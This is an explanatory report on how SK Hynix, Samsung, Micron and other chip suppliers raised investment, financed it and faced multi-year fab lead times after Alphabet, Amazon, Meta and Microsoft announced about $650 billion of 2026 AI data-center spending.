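# How Chip and Memory Suppliers Responded to the 2026 Surge in AI Data Center Spending

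## The 2026 spending plans and the companies that supply them

In January and February 2026, four American technology companies, Alphabet (the parent of Google), Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, announced plans for a combined total of about $650 billion in capital expenditure that year, most of it for data centers used to train and run artificial intelligence. Capital expenditure, or capex, is spending on long-lived assets such as buildings, machines and servers. The four companies are known as hyperscalers because they run very large cloud data centers. Much of their spending goes to the makers of servers, processors and memory chips. Memory was already scarce when they announced these plans, and during 2026 memory makers invested more, raised prices and signed longer contracts.

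The budgets were already growing steeply before 2026. Alphabet's capex rose from $52.5 billion in 2024 to $91.4 billion in 2025, according to Fortune (2026), and the company then said it would spend roughly twice that in 2026.

### The budgets and their revisions

In *Follow the CAPEX*, the investor and blogger Fitzgerald (2026) added up the four companies' guidance (their forecasts to shareholders) at three points in the year. The last column shows what each company spent in the third quarter.

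| Company | Guidance for 2026, January–February | July | October | Spent, July–September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion | $220 billion | $78.7 billion |
| Alphabet | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion | $195–205 billion | $51.4 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $130–145 billion | $135–145 billion | $34.9 billion |
| Microsoft | none given; estimate of over $140 billion | $175 billion | $170 billion | $45.2 billion |
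| Total | over $640 billion | $720–745 billion | $720–740 billion | over $210 billion |

More than a fifth of the $650 billion January total is Fitzgerald's own estimate of Microsoft's spending, $140 billion. On its January 28 call, Microsoft (2026) gave no figure for the year, only a forecast that capex would dip in the following quarter. The total also reflects spending near the middle of the other companies' ranges. With the low ends of those ranges and the same Microsoft estimate, it would be about $630 billion.

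Microsoft's row also omits the year's highest figure, which came between the dates of two columns. On April 29, Microsoft forecast spending of roughly $190 billion for calendar 2026, including about $25 billion from higher component prices. Analysts had expected $154.6 billion, and SiliconANGLE (2026) put the new figure 61% above the previous year's spending.

Three months later, Microsoft's forecast was $175 billion, lower only because of an accounting change. The company had raised its estimate of how long its data centers would last from 15 years to 25. Under US accounting rules, one test for a finance lease is whether it runs for the major part of the asset's life. A 15-year lease covers the whole life of a 15-year building but only 60% of the life of a 25-year one, so more of Microsoft's future leases would be operating leases, which it excludes from capex. Microsoft (2026) told analysts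 in July that its investment plans for the year were otherwise unchanged. Under the old accounting, the four companies' July total would have been about $735–760 billion.

The October cut of $5 billion had a different cause. Chittum's *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (2026) recounted that Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, attributed lower spending than analysts had predicted to late deliveries of capacity from outside suppliers. These suppliers are specialist AI cloud companies that buy accelerators, the processors built for AI calculations, and rent out access to them. According to the Chinese technology site 钛媒体 (TMTPost), Hood said the late capacity would arrive in the first half of 2027 and capex growth would speed up then. One specialist, IREN, moved its target of more than $4 billion in annualized revenue into 2027, and EconoTimes' *Microsoft Reports $45.2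 Billion in Capital Spending and Delayed Capacity Deliveries* (2026) relayed reports that Microsoft was reviewing its dealings with such firms. Hood also said that demand still exceeded supply, so the cut looks much more like a result of late deliveries than a sign that Microsoft wants less capacity.

The four companies' third-quarter spending rose 22% from the second quarter and 84% from a year earlier. By Fitzgerald's count, they had spent over $515 billion by the end of September and would have to spend more than $200 billion in the last three months to meet their October guidance. Alphabet alone would have to spend $63–73 billion, up from $51.4 billion in the third quarter. Amazon and Alphabet have both said they will spend considerably more in 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks combined spending of a trillion dollars is likely.

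The hyperscalers have also promised to buy more than their one-year budgets show. At the end of September, Alphabet had purchase commitments of $924 billion, more than four times its 2026 capex. It attributed them to multi-year agreements for computing equipment, inventory, leases and energy, so chips account for only part of the total.

### What the figures count

The useful capex figure for a chipmaker is the share spent on equipment. Microsoft spent roughly two thirds of its capex in the last quarter of 2025 on short-lived assets, mainly graphics processors (GPUs, the most common kind of accelerator) and ordinary central processors (CPUs). The rest went on assets meant to earn money for 15 years or more, chiefly data center sites. Alphabet's split is similar, but the company changed its categories during the year. In February, in Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call*, finance chief Anat Ashkenazi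 said about 60% of technical infrastructure spending went on servers and 40% on data centers and networking equipment. In October the company counted networking with servers and put their combined share at 65%. Because the categories differ, reading the two percentages as a trend overstates the shift toward servers.

Amazon's budget covers more outside AI than the others do. Amazon listed robotics and low-orbit satellites among the reasons for its $200 billion, and GeekWire pointed out that the company's capex also pays for warehouses and its delivery network, so it isn't directly comparable with the others. Chief executive Andy Jassy said that most of the money would go to Amazon Web Services (AWS), the cloud division, and most of that to AI. In the third quarter, AWS accounted for $51.1 billion of Amazon's $78.7 billion in capex, or about 65%. The other $27.6 billion, little of which went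 to AI chips, was nearly as much as Meta's total capex for the quarter.

Leases are the biggest obstacle to comparing the companies' capex figures. If Microsoft signed a $10 billion finance lease on a new data center, it would count the full amount as capex in the quarter when the lease started. Meta would count the same lease over many years, as it paid down the principal. Amazon's guidance of $220 billion is for cash capex, whereas its quarterly figure in the table includes finance leases. Alphabet builds most of its own data centers and leases only occasionally. The effect of leases can be large. Microsoft reported $37.5 billion of capex for the last quarter of 2025 but paid only $29.9 billion in cash for property and equipment that quarter.

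The companies' fiscal years differ. Alphabet, Amazon and Meta use calendar years, but Microsoft's fiscal year starts on July 1, so July to September 2026 was the first quarter of its fiscal 2027. Among the suppliers, Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC use calendar years, while Micron's fiscal year ends around the start of September and Nvidia's and Dell's around the end of January. All the hyperscaler guidance in the table is for calendar 2026.

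The totals are still useful, because capex rises under any of these accounting methods and an increase of 84% in a year is far too big for lease rules to explain. But a difference of $10 billion or $15 billion between two companies, or between two forecasts by the same company, may have nothing to do with the number of chips ordered. Higher memory prices also make the totals harder to interpret, since they raise capex without adding servers.

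### From the cloud budget to the chip factory

A hyperscaler's spending reaches memory manufacturers through several other companies. The hyperscaler first orders servers from an assembler, such as Taiwan's Foxconn and Quanta or the American company Dell. The assembler fits processors, memory, storage drives, power supplies and cooling into racks, the tall cabinets that fill a data center.

The accelerator is the most expensive part of an AI server. Nvidia designs most of the accelerators on the market, and AMD is its main competitor. Neither company has a chip factory, so both send their designs for advanced accelerators to TSMC in Taiwan, a foundry that makes chips for other firms.

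TSMC makes the processors in a fab, or chip factory. In the fab's cleanroom, a dust-free hall, machines build up many chips at once on a wafer, a silicon disc usually 300 millimeters across. A saw then cuts the chips apart. Advanced packaging joins the finished processor to stacks of memory so closely that they work as one unit. TSMC also does much of this packaging. This step needs its own machines and has its own limits, so a shortage there can delay accelerators even when the processors are ready.

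The memory comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States, which together make most of the world's DRAM. Unlike Nvidia and AMD, these companies design their chips and run their own fabs. Their memory for accelerators goes to the packaging plant, while ordinary memory modules and storage drives go into the server later. A large hyperscaler may negotiate for those modules and drives directly with the memory maker.

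Toolmakers, at the far end of the supply chain, sell machines to both foundries and memory makers. ASML of the Netherlands is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns on a wafer. Applied Materials and Lam Research in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan sell equipment for depositing, etching and cleaning the layers of a chip.

Google, Amazon and Microsoft design some of their own AI processors, called TPU, Trainium and Maia respectively. Amazon reported in February that it had received 1.4 million Trainium2 chips. In-house designs take business from Nvidia, but they don't ease demand on suppliers further down the chain, because these chips also need a foundry, packaging and memory. Amazon expects Trainium4, due in 2027, to have twice the high-bandwidth memory of Trainium3.

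### Why AI servers need so much memory

Three kinds of memory matter in AI data centers. DRAM is a computer's fast working memory, and it loses its contents when the power goes off. NAND flash is slower but keeps its data without power, and it is used in the solid-state drives that hold training data, documents and saved copies of models. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of eight, twelve or more DRAM chips, joined by thousands of vertical connections and mounted right beside the accelerator. HBM3E and HBM4 are successive generations of HBM.

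A language model needs memory first for its parameters, the numbers it learned in training, which must be stored where the processor can reach them. Meta's openly released Llama 3 70B has 70 billion parameters, which fill 140 gigabytes at two bytes each. A model with a trillion parameters needs about 1,000 gigabytes even at one byte each. Nvidia's B300 accelerator has 288 gigabytes of HBM, so four of them could hold such a model, with only about 150 gigabytes left for the other data needed to run it.

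Room is needed because the model also keeps notes. For every token (a word or part of a word) in a conversation, it stores intermediate results so as not to compute them again. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, and in each layer it stores two sets of values for eight so-called heads, with 128 numbers per head and two bytes per number:

2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes, or about a third of a megabyte per token.

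A conversation of 100,000 tokens takes up about 33 gigabytes of memory. Five such conversations at once need more memory than the model itself. AI agents that work for hours, reading files as they go, quickly increase the memory needed for conversations.

Memory speed matters as much as memory size. To produce one token, the processor running Llama must read all 140 gigabytes of parameters. A B300 reads its HBM at about eight terabytes a second, so one pass takes around 17 thousandths of a second. A server processor with twelve channels of ordinary DRAM reads about 0.6 terabytes a second and would need almost a quarter of a second. Operators can use each pass to serve many users at once, but holding all those users' conversations requires more memory.

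AI servers use ordinary DRAM as well as HBM. A full rack of 72 B300 accelerators contains about 20 terabytes of HBM, and the 36 central processors that manage them have about 17 terabytes of other DRAM. Together, that is as much memory as in more than 2,000 laptops with 16 gigabytes each. HBM and laptop memory are made from the same kind of wafer, often in the same company's fabs, so an order for AI servers can leave a PC maker short of memory.

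### Who announced what, and when

The dates do not fit very well with the idea that chipmakers decided to expand in early 2026 because the hyperscalers had published enormous budgets.

TSMC set its 2026 investment budget in mid-January, before any of the four hyperscalers had reported. Microsoft and Meta reported on the afternoon of January 28 in the United States, and SK Hynix and Samsung held their calls within hours, on January 29 in Korea. Alphabet gave its guidance on February 4 and Amazon on February 5, about a week after the Korean calls. Micron reported results in December and March.

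The gap of a week matters because most of the surprise came at the end of it. On January 26, Otto (2026), in *Microsoft and Meta earnings preview*, reported an average forecast of almost $500 billion in 2026 capex for the four hyperscalers and Apple. Analysts expected nearly $110 billion from Meta, but the midpoint of its guidance was $125 billion, about $15 billion more. Microsoft gave no annual figure to compare. Alphabet then announced $175–185 billion, where analysts had expected $115–120 billion, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Alphabet’s 2026 capex forecast soars* (2026). The next day Amazon announced $200 billion, where Wall Street had expected $160 billion, according to CRN's *Amazon Q4 Earnings*. Together, Alphabet's and Amazon's plans exceeded forecasts by a little over $100 billion, and Samsung and SK Hynix held their calls before either company had published its figure.

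The suppliers may still have known a good deal about the spending plans. A hyperscaler that wants thousands of racks has to talk to its suppliers long before it tells its shareholders, and memory makers see orders that analysts do not. Alphabet had also said publicly in October 2025 that it planned a "significant increase" in spending for the coming year (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The shortage began before the budgets were announced. Microsoft told analysts on January 28 that some customers had bought PCs and server software early, ahead of rising memory prices, and Amazon listed memory chips among the supply risks in its February 5 guidance.

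On February 4, Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said he expected the company to be short of supply all year, and that how far it could close the gap between demand and capacity in 2026 depended on what it had done in earlier years. By the same logic, much of the memory that suppliers shipped in 2026 came from fabs and machines they had ordered before the $650 billion budget was announced.

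The suppliers' actions were a response only in the sense that they responded to AI demand, which had been building through 2025 and which the February budgets made public. TSMC's January budget cannot have been a reaction to the February announcements, and the first plans from Samsung and SK Hynix can at most have taken into account what Meta and Microsoft had said a few hours earlier. Increases that suppliers made after February 5 are more likely to have been reactions to the announcements, but their timing alone is weak evidence, because memory prices were rising over the same months and would have given any memory maker a reason to build.

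## How much SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron raised their investment

All three large memory makers planned to invest at least about 50% more in 2026 than in 2025. Micron planned the largest percentage increase, and Samsung planned the largest absolute increase. Revenue grew even faster because memory prices were soaring, so by autumn each company was spending a much smaller share of its sales on new capacity than in 2025.

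| | Previous year | Plan for 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix | about 30 trillion won ($21 billion) | at least 45 trillion won ($31 billion) | about 50% |
| Samsung, whole company | 52.7 trillion won ($37 billion) | 84.4 trillion won ($64 billion) | 60% |
| Samsung, chips only | 47.5 trillion won ($33 billion) | 76.8 trillion won ($58 billion) | 62% |
| Micron (fiscal years) | $13.8 billion | over $25 billion | over 80% |

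The three chip budgets total about $114 billion, or roughly a sixth of what the four hyperscalers planned to spend in 2026. The periods don't match exactly, because Micron's fiscal 2026 began about four months before the calendar year that the Korean rows cover. Samsung's row also overstates its spending on memory, since its chip division makes processors too, some of them for other companies.

The won figures are a better guide to growth than the dollar figures. The exchange rate was about 1,533 won to the dollar in late June and about 1,327 in late October, so a budget that stayed the same in won would have grown 16% in dollars. Samsung's total rose 60% in won but about 71% in dollars, even though the company had spent much of the money while the won was weaker.

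### SK Hynix

In October 2025, three months before the first hyperscaler budgets, SK Hynix already expected to invest more the following year, according to RTTNews' *SK hynix Q3 profit climbs*. On January 29 it promised more but still gave no amount. Newsquawk's *SK Hynix (000660 KS) expects a considerable increase in capex during 2026* reported this to traders as "a considerable increase". SK Hynix's *Amendment No. 2 to Form F-1* (2026), the prospectus it filed on July 6 for a US share sale, still said only that capex would rise "considerably".

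SK Hynix gave the number later in July, with its second-quarter results. Bits&Chips' *SK Hynix raises annual chip investment to record $31B* reported at least 45 trillion won, about 50% more than in 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Memory maker SK hynix's profit rises 557% amid global shortage* put the new guidance in the "high 40 trillion won range". The two reports are compatible, and 48 trillion won ($33 billion) is a reasonable single figure for calculations.

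If 45 trillion won is a 50% increase, SK Hynix invested about 30 trillion won in 2025. The prospectus shows that the company paid less than that in cash for property, plant and equipment that year, 27.5 trillion won ($19 billion). Companies often pay for machines months after recording them as investment, which may explain the difference. Compared with the cash figure, 45 trillion won would be a 64% increase.

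SK Hynix had not yet spent most of its 2026 money when it announced the total. In the first quarter it paid 7.7 trillion won ($5.2 billion) for plant and equipment, only 22% more than a year earlier. To reach 45 trillion won, it would have to spend an average of more than 12 trillion in each remaining quarter. A slow start is normal for a company that puts up buildings first and installs machines later, but it means spending rose much less in the early months of the shortage than the increase planned for the full year.

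SK Hynix has again promised a large increase in investment for 2027 without giving an amount. *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会* (董, 2026), a Chinese report of the company's October 28 call, says the money will go toward machines for more advanced production processes, the start of production at a new fab, and faster work on sites in South Korea and abroad. Finance chief Kim Woo-hyun also forecast that capex by the world's cloud companies would grow more than 60% in 2027. SK Hynix's own increase will depend on the customer demand it can foresee, profitability and the efficiency of the investment, according to Edaily's *내년 투자 규모 확대…투자 단계적 집행* (2026).

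Much larger sums were also reported during the year, but they cover multiple years. In March, The Korea Times (2026) reported that SK Hynix would need an additional 600 trillion won (about $400 billion) over the next few years. In June, SK Hynix and Samsung joined a government-backed plan in which, according to Bits&Chips, they pledged about $2.1 trillion for chips through 2040. That would average around $145 billion a year, compared with the roughly $89 billion that the two planned to spend on chips in 2026. The pledge leaves both companies free to order very little in any given year, so their annual budgets are much better evidence of how they were responding to the shortage.

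### Samsung

Samsung invested 52.7 trillion won across the whole company in 2025, including 47.5 trillion in its chip division and 2.8 trillion in displays, according to Samsung Electronics' *FY 2025 CAPEX Results* (2026). The chip division spent its share mainly on moving existing lines to more advanced processes and on other upgrades. On January 29, the day it published these results, Samsung said its spending would rise significantly in 2026. Digital Today reported that Kim Jae-joon, a vice president of the memory business, said spending would rise because Samsung had new fabs and cleanroom space to use and wanted more capacity for its newest generations of DRAM and NAND.

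In March, Bloomberg's *Samsung to Invest Record $73 Billion in AI Chip Comeback Bid* (2026) reported that Samsung would spend more than 110 trillion won on chip capacity and research in 2026, an increase of 22%. This was the largest figure in the industry. Comparing it with the 52.7 trillion won figure for 2025 would wrongly suggest that Samsung had doubled its investment. A 22% increase implies a 2025 total of about 90 trillion won, so the two figures probably cover different kinds of spending.

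That is wrong, because if 110 trillion won is 22% more than the year before, the 2025 figure on the same basis was about 90 trillion. Capex was only 52.7 trillion of that, so the other 37 trillion or so ($26 billion) must be mostly research. Research spending pays for engineers, trial wafers and new designs, which may lead to better memory chips in later years. But it doesn't add machines to a production line, and capex by definition excludes most of it. Bloomberg's comparison with TSMC's capex budget of roughly $50 billion has the same flaw, since TSMC's figure excludes research.

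On October 29 Samsung said it planned capex of 84.4 trillion won for 2026, including 76.8 trillion, or 91%, for the chip division, according to 권 (2026), in *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상" [DS 컨콜종합]*. The total can be compared with January's figure.

The March and October figures give only a rough idea of whether Samsung raised its capex plan in between. If research spending stayed near 37 trillion won, the March total left about 73 trillion for capex, about 11 trillion less than the October plan. But the March total was "more than" 110 trillion, and research spending may well have grown too, so the figures are consistent with anything from no revision to a large one.

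### Micron

Micron publicly revised its forecast more often than the Korean companies. It spent $13.8 billion in fiscal 2025, after deducting government grants and similar items, according to Micron's *Record fiscal Q4 and full-year revenue driven by AI data center growth* (2025). It first planned to spend about $18 billion in fiscal 2026, then raised that to $20 billion in December 2025 and to more than $25 billion in March 2026. Analysts had expected $22.4 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Micron’s Capital Spending Growth Overshadows Booming Sales* (2026).

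Micron raised its investment forecast by at least $5 billion between December and March. The hyperscalers published their budgets in that period, but Micron's own sales growth explains the increase equally well. Its revenue rose to $41.5 billion in the quarter ending in May, from $23.9 billion in the previous quarter.

Micron also said in March that it would spend over $10 billion more in fiscal 2027 than in fiscal 2026, for a total of more than $35 billion. At the end of September, it forecast spending about $25 billion in the first half of fiscal 2027 alone (roughly September 2026 to February 2027) and more in the second half. That would bring the year's total to more than $50 billion, twice the fiscal 2026 figure that had surprised analysts in March.

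Most of Micron's additional spending is for building fabs rather than buying machines, according to TMTPost's *美光科技：2027财年上半年资本支出约为250亿美元，下半年将更高*. Finance chief Mark Murphy said the company was committing so much so soon because long-term orders gave it a clear enough view of future demand and because fabs on new sites need a very long lead time. A budget weighted toward construction will add little to memory output in the year Micron spends it.

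### Capital intensity

Capital intensity is capital expenditure divided by revenue. A company that sells 100 won of chips and spends 30 won on buildings and machines has a capital intensity of 30%. Memory makers and their investors use the ratio to judge whether a company is expanding faster than its business can support.

On January 29 SK Hynix said its capex would rise a lot but hold steady as a share of revenue, because revenue would rise too. Reports of the call differ on the share. The Korea Times' *SK hynix eyes ‘overwhelming dominance’ in HBM4 competition* quoted the company as saying "around 30 percent of revenue", while Digital Today reported the mid-30s. Both said the company would "maintain" its share, and its accounts make the lower figure more plausible. Its cash payments for plant and equipment in 2025 were 28% of that year's revenue of 97.1 trillion won, and the 30 trillion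 won implied by its July guidance would be 31%.

The table below gives cash figures from SK hynix's prospectus. Revenue for 2023 and 2024 is calculated from the company's reported profit or loss and net margin.

| | Revenue | Cash from operations | Paid for plant and equipment | Capital intensity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 32.8 trillion won ($25 billion) | 4.3 trillion won ($3 billion) | 8.3 trillion won ($6 billion) | 25% |
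| 2024 | 66.2 trillion won ($49 billion) | 29.8 trillion won ($22 billion) | 15.9 trillion won ($12 billion) | 24% |
| 2025 | 97.1 trillion won ($68 billion) | 53.4 trillion won ($38 billion) | 27.5 trillion won ($19 billion) | 28% |
| January–March 2026 | 52.6 trillion won ($36 billion) | 26.3 trillion won ($18 billion) | 7.7 trillion won ($5 billion) | 15% |

The ratio had already halved by March. Later quarters pushed it down further. SK Hynix had revenue of 79.3 trillion won ($53 billion) in the second quarter and 104.6 trillion ($79 billion) in the third, the latter reported by Nam (2026), in *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*. Revenue for the first nine months was therefore:

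52.6 + 79.3 + 104.6 = 236.5 trillion won

Even if SK Hynix had sold nothing after September, a full year's capex of 48 trillion won would have been only 20% of its revenue. If fourth-quarter revenue merely matches the third quarter's, the year's total will be about 341 trillion won, and capital intensity will be:

48 ÷ 341 = 14%

The conclusion holds whether the January figure was 30% or 35%. Even to keep the ratio at 30%, SK Hynix would have had to spend 102 trillion won ($77 billion) in 2026, more than twice what it planned.

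The ratio of investment to revenue fell because memory prices rose. In the first quarter, SK Hynix sold about as much DRAM, measured in bits, as in the quarter before, but its average price in dollars rose by around 65%. It sold about 10% less NAND at prices around 75% higher. Revenue from higher prices requires no additional machines, so the ratio can fall without any cut in investment. Although the ratio fell sharply, SK Hynix's planned spending on buildings and machines was growing faster than in any recent year except 2024 and 2025, when spending started from a much lower level.

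Samsung's chip division also increased its capex more slowly than its revenue grew. In the last quarter of 2025, its revenue was 44 trillion won ($31 billion), and its capex that year averaged 11.9 trillion won a quarter, or 27% of that revenue. In the third quarter of 2026, revenue was 147.1 trillion won ($111 billion), and planned annual capex averaged 19.2 trillion won a quarter, or 13%. These percentages are approximate because Samsung's spending is uneven over the year, but the share would have fallen under any plausible split between quarters.

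Micron's capex seems to have stopped falling as a share of revenue, at a little over half its fiscal 2025 level of 37%. *마이크론, 4분기 매출 73조…1년 새 4.8배 '사상 최대'* (박, 2026) reported fiscal 2026 revenue of $133.2 billion, so the $25 billion minimum capex that Micron forecast in March would be 19% of revenue. Micron expects revenue of about $61.5 billion for the quarter from September to November 2026. If the next quarter matches that, the $25 billion of capex planned for the half-year would be 20% of the $123 billion in revenue.

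### Capex discipline

In January Kim Woo-hyun, SK Hynix's finance chief, said the company would keep to its "capex discipline", by which he meant weighing how predictable demand was and how efficiently it could use the money. Memory companies often use the phrase to promise shareholders that they will not build simply because prices are high and cash is plentiful.

SK Hynix splits a large project into stages and commits to each one separately. A fab's site and outer building take longest, so the company starts them early. It then decides when to fit out the cleanroom, when to install machines and how fast to raise output. According to Edaily's report of the July call, the company promised to proceed "in stages" through construction, equipment and production, depending on customer demand and investment efficiency. The approach is older than the 2026 boom. In October 2024, Asia Economy's *[Concall]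 SK Hynix "Increased Infrastructure Investment Next Year* quoted a plan to adjust the start of mass production at new fabs to the pace of demand.

Working in stages is attractive because an empty building costs far less than an equipped one. If demand weakens after the shell is up, SK Hynix can leave part of it empty and lose only the cost of construction. If demand holds, it can install equipment without waiting for construction. The drawback is that the company always has some space it could have equipped sooner, which hurts its customers during a shortage.

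The memory makers adopted this caution because they had lost a lot of money without it. SK hynix's prospectus describes how this usually happens. Several makers invest at once when demand looks strong, and their new fabs open together after demand has weakened. Prices then fall for everyone. Makers tend to keep producing as prices fall because their chips are nearly interchangeable with their rivals' and an idle fab costs nearly as much to own as a full one.

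During the last slump, SK Hynix's DRAM sales volume fell by about 20% in the first quarter of 2023, and its DRAM prices fell by nearly as much. The company ended the year with a net loss of 9.1 trillion won ($7 billion). It spent only 8.3 trillion won on plant and equipment that year, less than a third of what it would spend two years later. This low spending probably caused some of the 2026 shortage, since SK Hynix did not order fabs and machines that could have been producing memory by then.

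Shareholders still watch for signs that memory makers are expanding too quickly again. Bloomberg reported that when Micron raised its spending forecast in March, the increase overshadowed a strong sales outlook. Expanding too quickly in a boom may leave a company with years of losses, which is worse than giving up some sales by expanding too slowly.

All three companies earn more when DRAM is scarce, so "discipline" could be a polite word for holding back supply while prices climb. If that were happening, one would expect to see figures like a capital intensity of 14% at a company with an 80% operating margin. SK Hynix plainly could have paid for more than it ordered.

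The budget revisions suggest that a wish to keep supply short is not the full explanation. SK Hynix and Micron both raised their budgets as the shortage deepened, and Micron is now putting most of its additional money into buildings, which would be an odd choice if it wanted supply to stay short. Money was also not the only limit in 2026, because machines can't be installed until cleanrooms are finished. If the makers leave the cleanrooms now under construction half empty after they open, while customers are still short of memory, the suspicion that they are holding back supply will look much stronger.

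Customers have meanwhile given the makers more of the certainty about demand that disciplined investment requires. SK Hynix has long-term agreements covering more than half of its production capacity for 2027 and 2028, according to Nam, and Murphy cited such orders as a reason for Micron's much larger budget. With this stronger evidence of demand, a company can double its spending without relaxing its investment discipline.

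### How the companies paid for it

Cash from existing business paid for nearly all of the 2026 expansion. This was a change from 2023, when SK Hynix's operations brought in only about half the cash it spent on plant and equipment, and it took on 7 trillion won ($5 billion) of net borrowing. Its operations brought in almost twice as much as it spent on plant and equipment in 2025, and more than three times as much in the first quarter of 2026.

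Micron went through the same change a little later. In fiscal 2025 it had $3.7 billion left after capital spending. By December 2025 it had paid off $2.7 billion of debt in a quarter and held slightly more cash than debt, according to BitcoinMiningStock's *Micron Technology, Inc. Q1 FY2026 Earnings Call*. Micron (2026) reported that its operations generated $25.4 billion in the quarter ending in May 2026, enough to cover the minimum capital spending it had forecast in March for the entire year. The $25 billion it plans to spend in the first half of fiscal 2027 averages $12.5 billion a quarter, about half of that cash flow.

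Samsung's chip division made an operating profit of 106.5 trillion won ($80 billion) in the third quarter, more than the entire company planned to invest in all of 2026. Operating profit isn't the same as cash, though, and Samsung must pay tax on it.

SK Hynix nevertheless raised money from new shareholders in July by listing American depositary shares on the Nasdaq. These are certificates that trade in dollars and represent shares held in the company's home country. SK Hynix issued 17.79 million new ordinary shares, increasing the number outstanding by about 2.5%, and divided each into ten certificates. The prospectus estimated the proceeds at $28.0 billion after costs, while Morningstar's *SK Hynix* put them at 40 trillion won. Morningstar's *Forget SpaceX—SK Hynix’s record US IPO tests the AI trade’s hottest corner* cited a count by the research firm Renaissance Capital that ranked the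 offering as the second-largest IPO ever.

In the prospectus, SK Hynix earmarked the money for specific projects. By 2030, it planned to spend another 26.6 trillion won on the building for its first fab at Yongin, excluding the machines inside, and 18.9 trillion on a packaging plant at Cheongju. It also planned to buy extreme ultraviolet machines for about 11.9 trillion won by the end of 2027. The share sale would cover about three quarters of the 57.4 trillion won ($37 billion) total. Only 7.9 trillion won ($5 billion) of the construction spending fell in 2026, so the listing had little to do with that year's increase.

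SK Hynix could have paid for the entire list without selling the new shares. At the end of September it had 114.5 trillion won in cash and 15.8 trillion in debt, according to *SK海力士 2026 财年前三季度报归母净利润 173.68 万亿韩元* (杨, 2026). Based on the changes since June given in the same article, it had about 88 trillion won in cash and 18.6 trillion in debt at the end of June, before the listing. Its cash minus debt was then 69.4 trillion won ($45 billion), more than the cost of the projects.

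One of the two remaining explanations for the sale is insurance against a slump, since money raised from shareholders doesn't have to be paid back. SK Hynix borrowed to get through 2023 and expects to need 600 trillion won, so it has reason to raise money while its share price is high. The company was aiming for net cash of 100 trillion won, which *SK Hynix to list on Nasdaq next month* (Lee, 2026) described as within reach in June. It had 98.7 trillion won ($74 billion) by the end of September.

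The other explanation for the sale is that SK Hynix wanted a higher share price. It had higher revenue than Micron and a larger share of the market, but investors valued Micron more highly relative to its profits. Jing Jie Yu, an analyst at Morningstar, saw the sale mainly as a way to close that gap by offering the shares to American investors. His view is more convincing than the stated purpose because by October SK Hynix was planning to return about 100 trillion won ($75 billion) to shareholders for 2026, roughly two and a half times what it had raised in July.

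## Why new memory capacity takes years to arrive

By autumn 2026 the memory makers had far more cash than they could quickly use to increase chip production. On July 30 Kim Jae-joon of Samsung's memory business told analysts that a new fab takes more than three years to reach production, according to a transcript on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. He expected no significant new supply industry-wide before 2028. By his estimate, a fab approved in the week the hyperscalers announced their budgets would start production in 2029. In 2026, the makers could raise output only by fitting more bits on each wafer or by equipping cleanrooms they had already started building.

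### From a board's decision to a shipped chip

A new fab needs land, permits, water and electricity before construction can start, and the time this takes varies widely. SK Hynix announced its Yongin site, south of Seoul, in February 2019 and started building the first fab there six years later. Micron announced a site in New York State in October 2022 and broke ground in January 2026, after a long environmental review. Access to electricity can determine the schedule for the whole project, because a large fab draws hundreds of megawatts day and night and even a short power cut can ruin the wafers inside.

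SK Hynix's newest fab, M15X in Cheongju, shows how fast a company can build when it already has a site. The board approved construction on land beside the company's M15 fab in April 2024. Builders usually need about a year for the shell, whose thick floors keep vibration away from the machines. The cleanroom, with its air filters and pipes for gases, chemicals and very pure water, takes another six to nine months. SK Hynix opened the M15X cleanroom in October 2025, about 18 months after approval.

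Most chipmaking machines arrive six months to a year after the order. An extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machine can take well over a year, so a company has to order it while the cleanroom is still under construction. After delivery, technicians connect each machine to power, gas and vacuum lines and adjust it until its results match the other machines' results. SK Hynix planned to run the first wafers at M15X in February 2026, four months after the cleanroom opened.

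Those first wafers are mostly for testing. A DRAM wafer goes through more than a thousand steps over roughly three months, and engineers can't tell whether all the steps worked until the chips are finished. They correct the process and run more wafers until enough of the chips are good. Customers then test samples for speed, heat and reliability before accepting deliveries. This qualification usually takes three to six months for a process that already works in another fab, and longer for a new product such as HBM4.

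Output then rises gradually as more machines arrive and the share of good chips improves. On its September 30 call, Micron told analysts that a new fab usually takes several quarters after its first output to contribute much, according to Wallstreetcn's transcript. 董 reported from SK Hynix's October call that M15X will reach full output by the end of 2026, about ten months after its first wafers.

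The table gives rough times for each step. Some of the steps overlap.

| Step | Usual time | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Site, permits and power | a few months on an existing campus, three to six years on a new one | Yongin, six years |
| Building shell | about 12 months | M15X, 18 months including the cleanroom |
| Cleanroom | 6–9 months | see above |
| Delivery and installation of the first machines | 4–6 months, after ordering 6–18 months ahead | M15X, four months |
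| Qualification | 3–6 months, longer for a new product | |
| Ramp to full output | 9–18 months | M15X, about ten months including qualification |

M15X did not have to wait for a site, and it will still have taken about 32 months to go from approval to full output. Samsung's estimate that a new fab takes more than three years therefore looks realistic, even though Samsung profits when customers believe memory will stay scarce.

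### Which fabs open when

Micron gave its output dates on the September call, and SK Hynix confirmed on its October call that the first Yongin fab would start production in 2027.

| Project | Starting point | First output |
|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix M15X, Cheongju | approval, April 2024 | early 2026 |
| SK Hynix first fab, Yongin | start of construction, February 2025 | 2027 |
| Samsung P5, Pyeongtaek | restart of construction, November 2025 | 2028 |
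| Micron Tongluo, Taiwan | agreement to buy an existing fab, January 2026 | mid-2027 (first significant shipments) |
| Micron first fab, Idaho | start of construction, October 2023 | mid-2027 |
| Micron second fab, Idaho | announcement, June 2025 | end of 2028 |
| Micron NAND fab, Singapore | groundbreaking, January 2026 | second half of 2028 |
| Micron DRAM expansion, Japan | groundbreaking, summer 2026 | end of 2028 |
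| Micron first fab, New York | groundbreaking, January 2026 | 2030 |

Only M15X produced anything in 2026. Most of the other projects start between mid-2027 and the end of 2028, and after several quarters of ramp their output will matter mainly in 2028 and 2029. (So many openings close together are also the usual beginning of a glut.)

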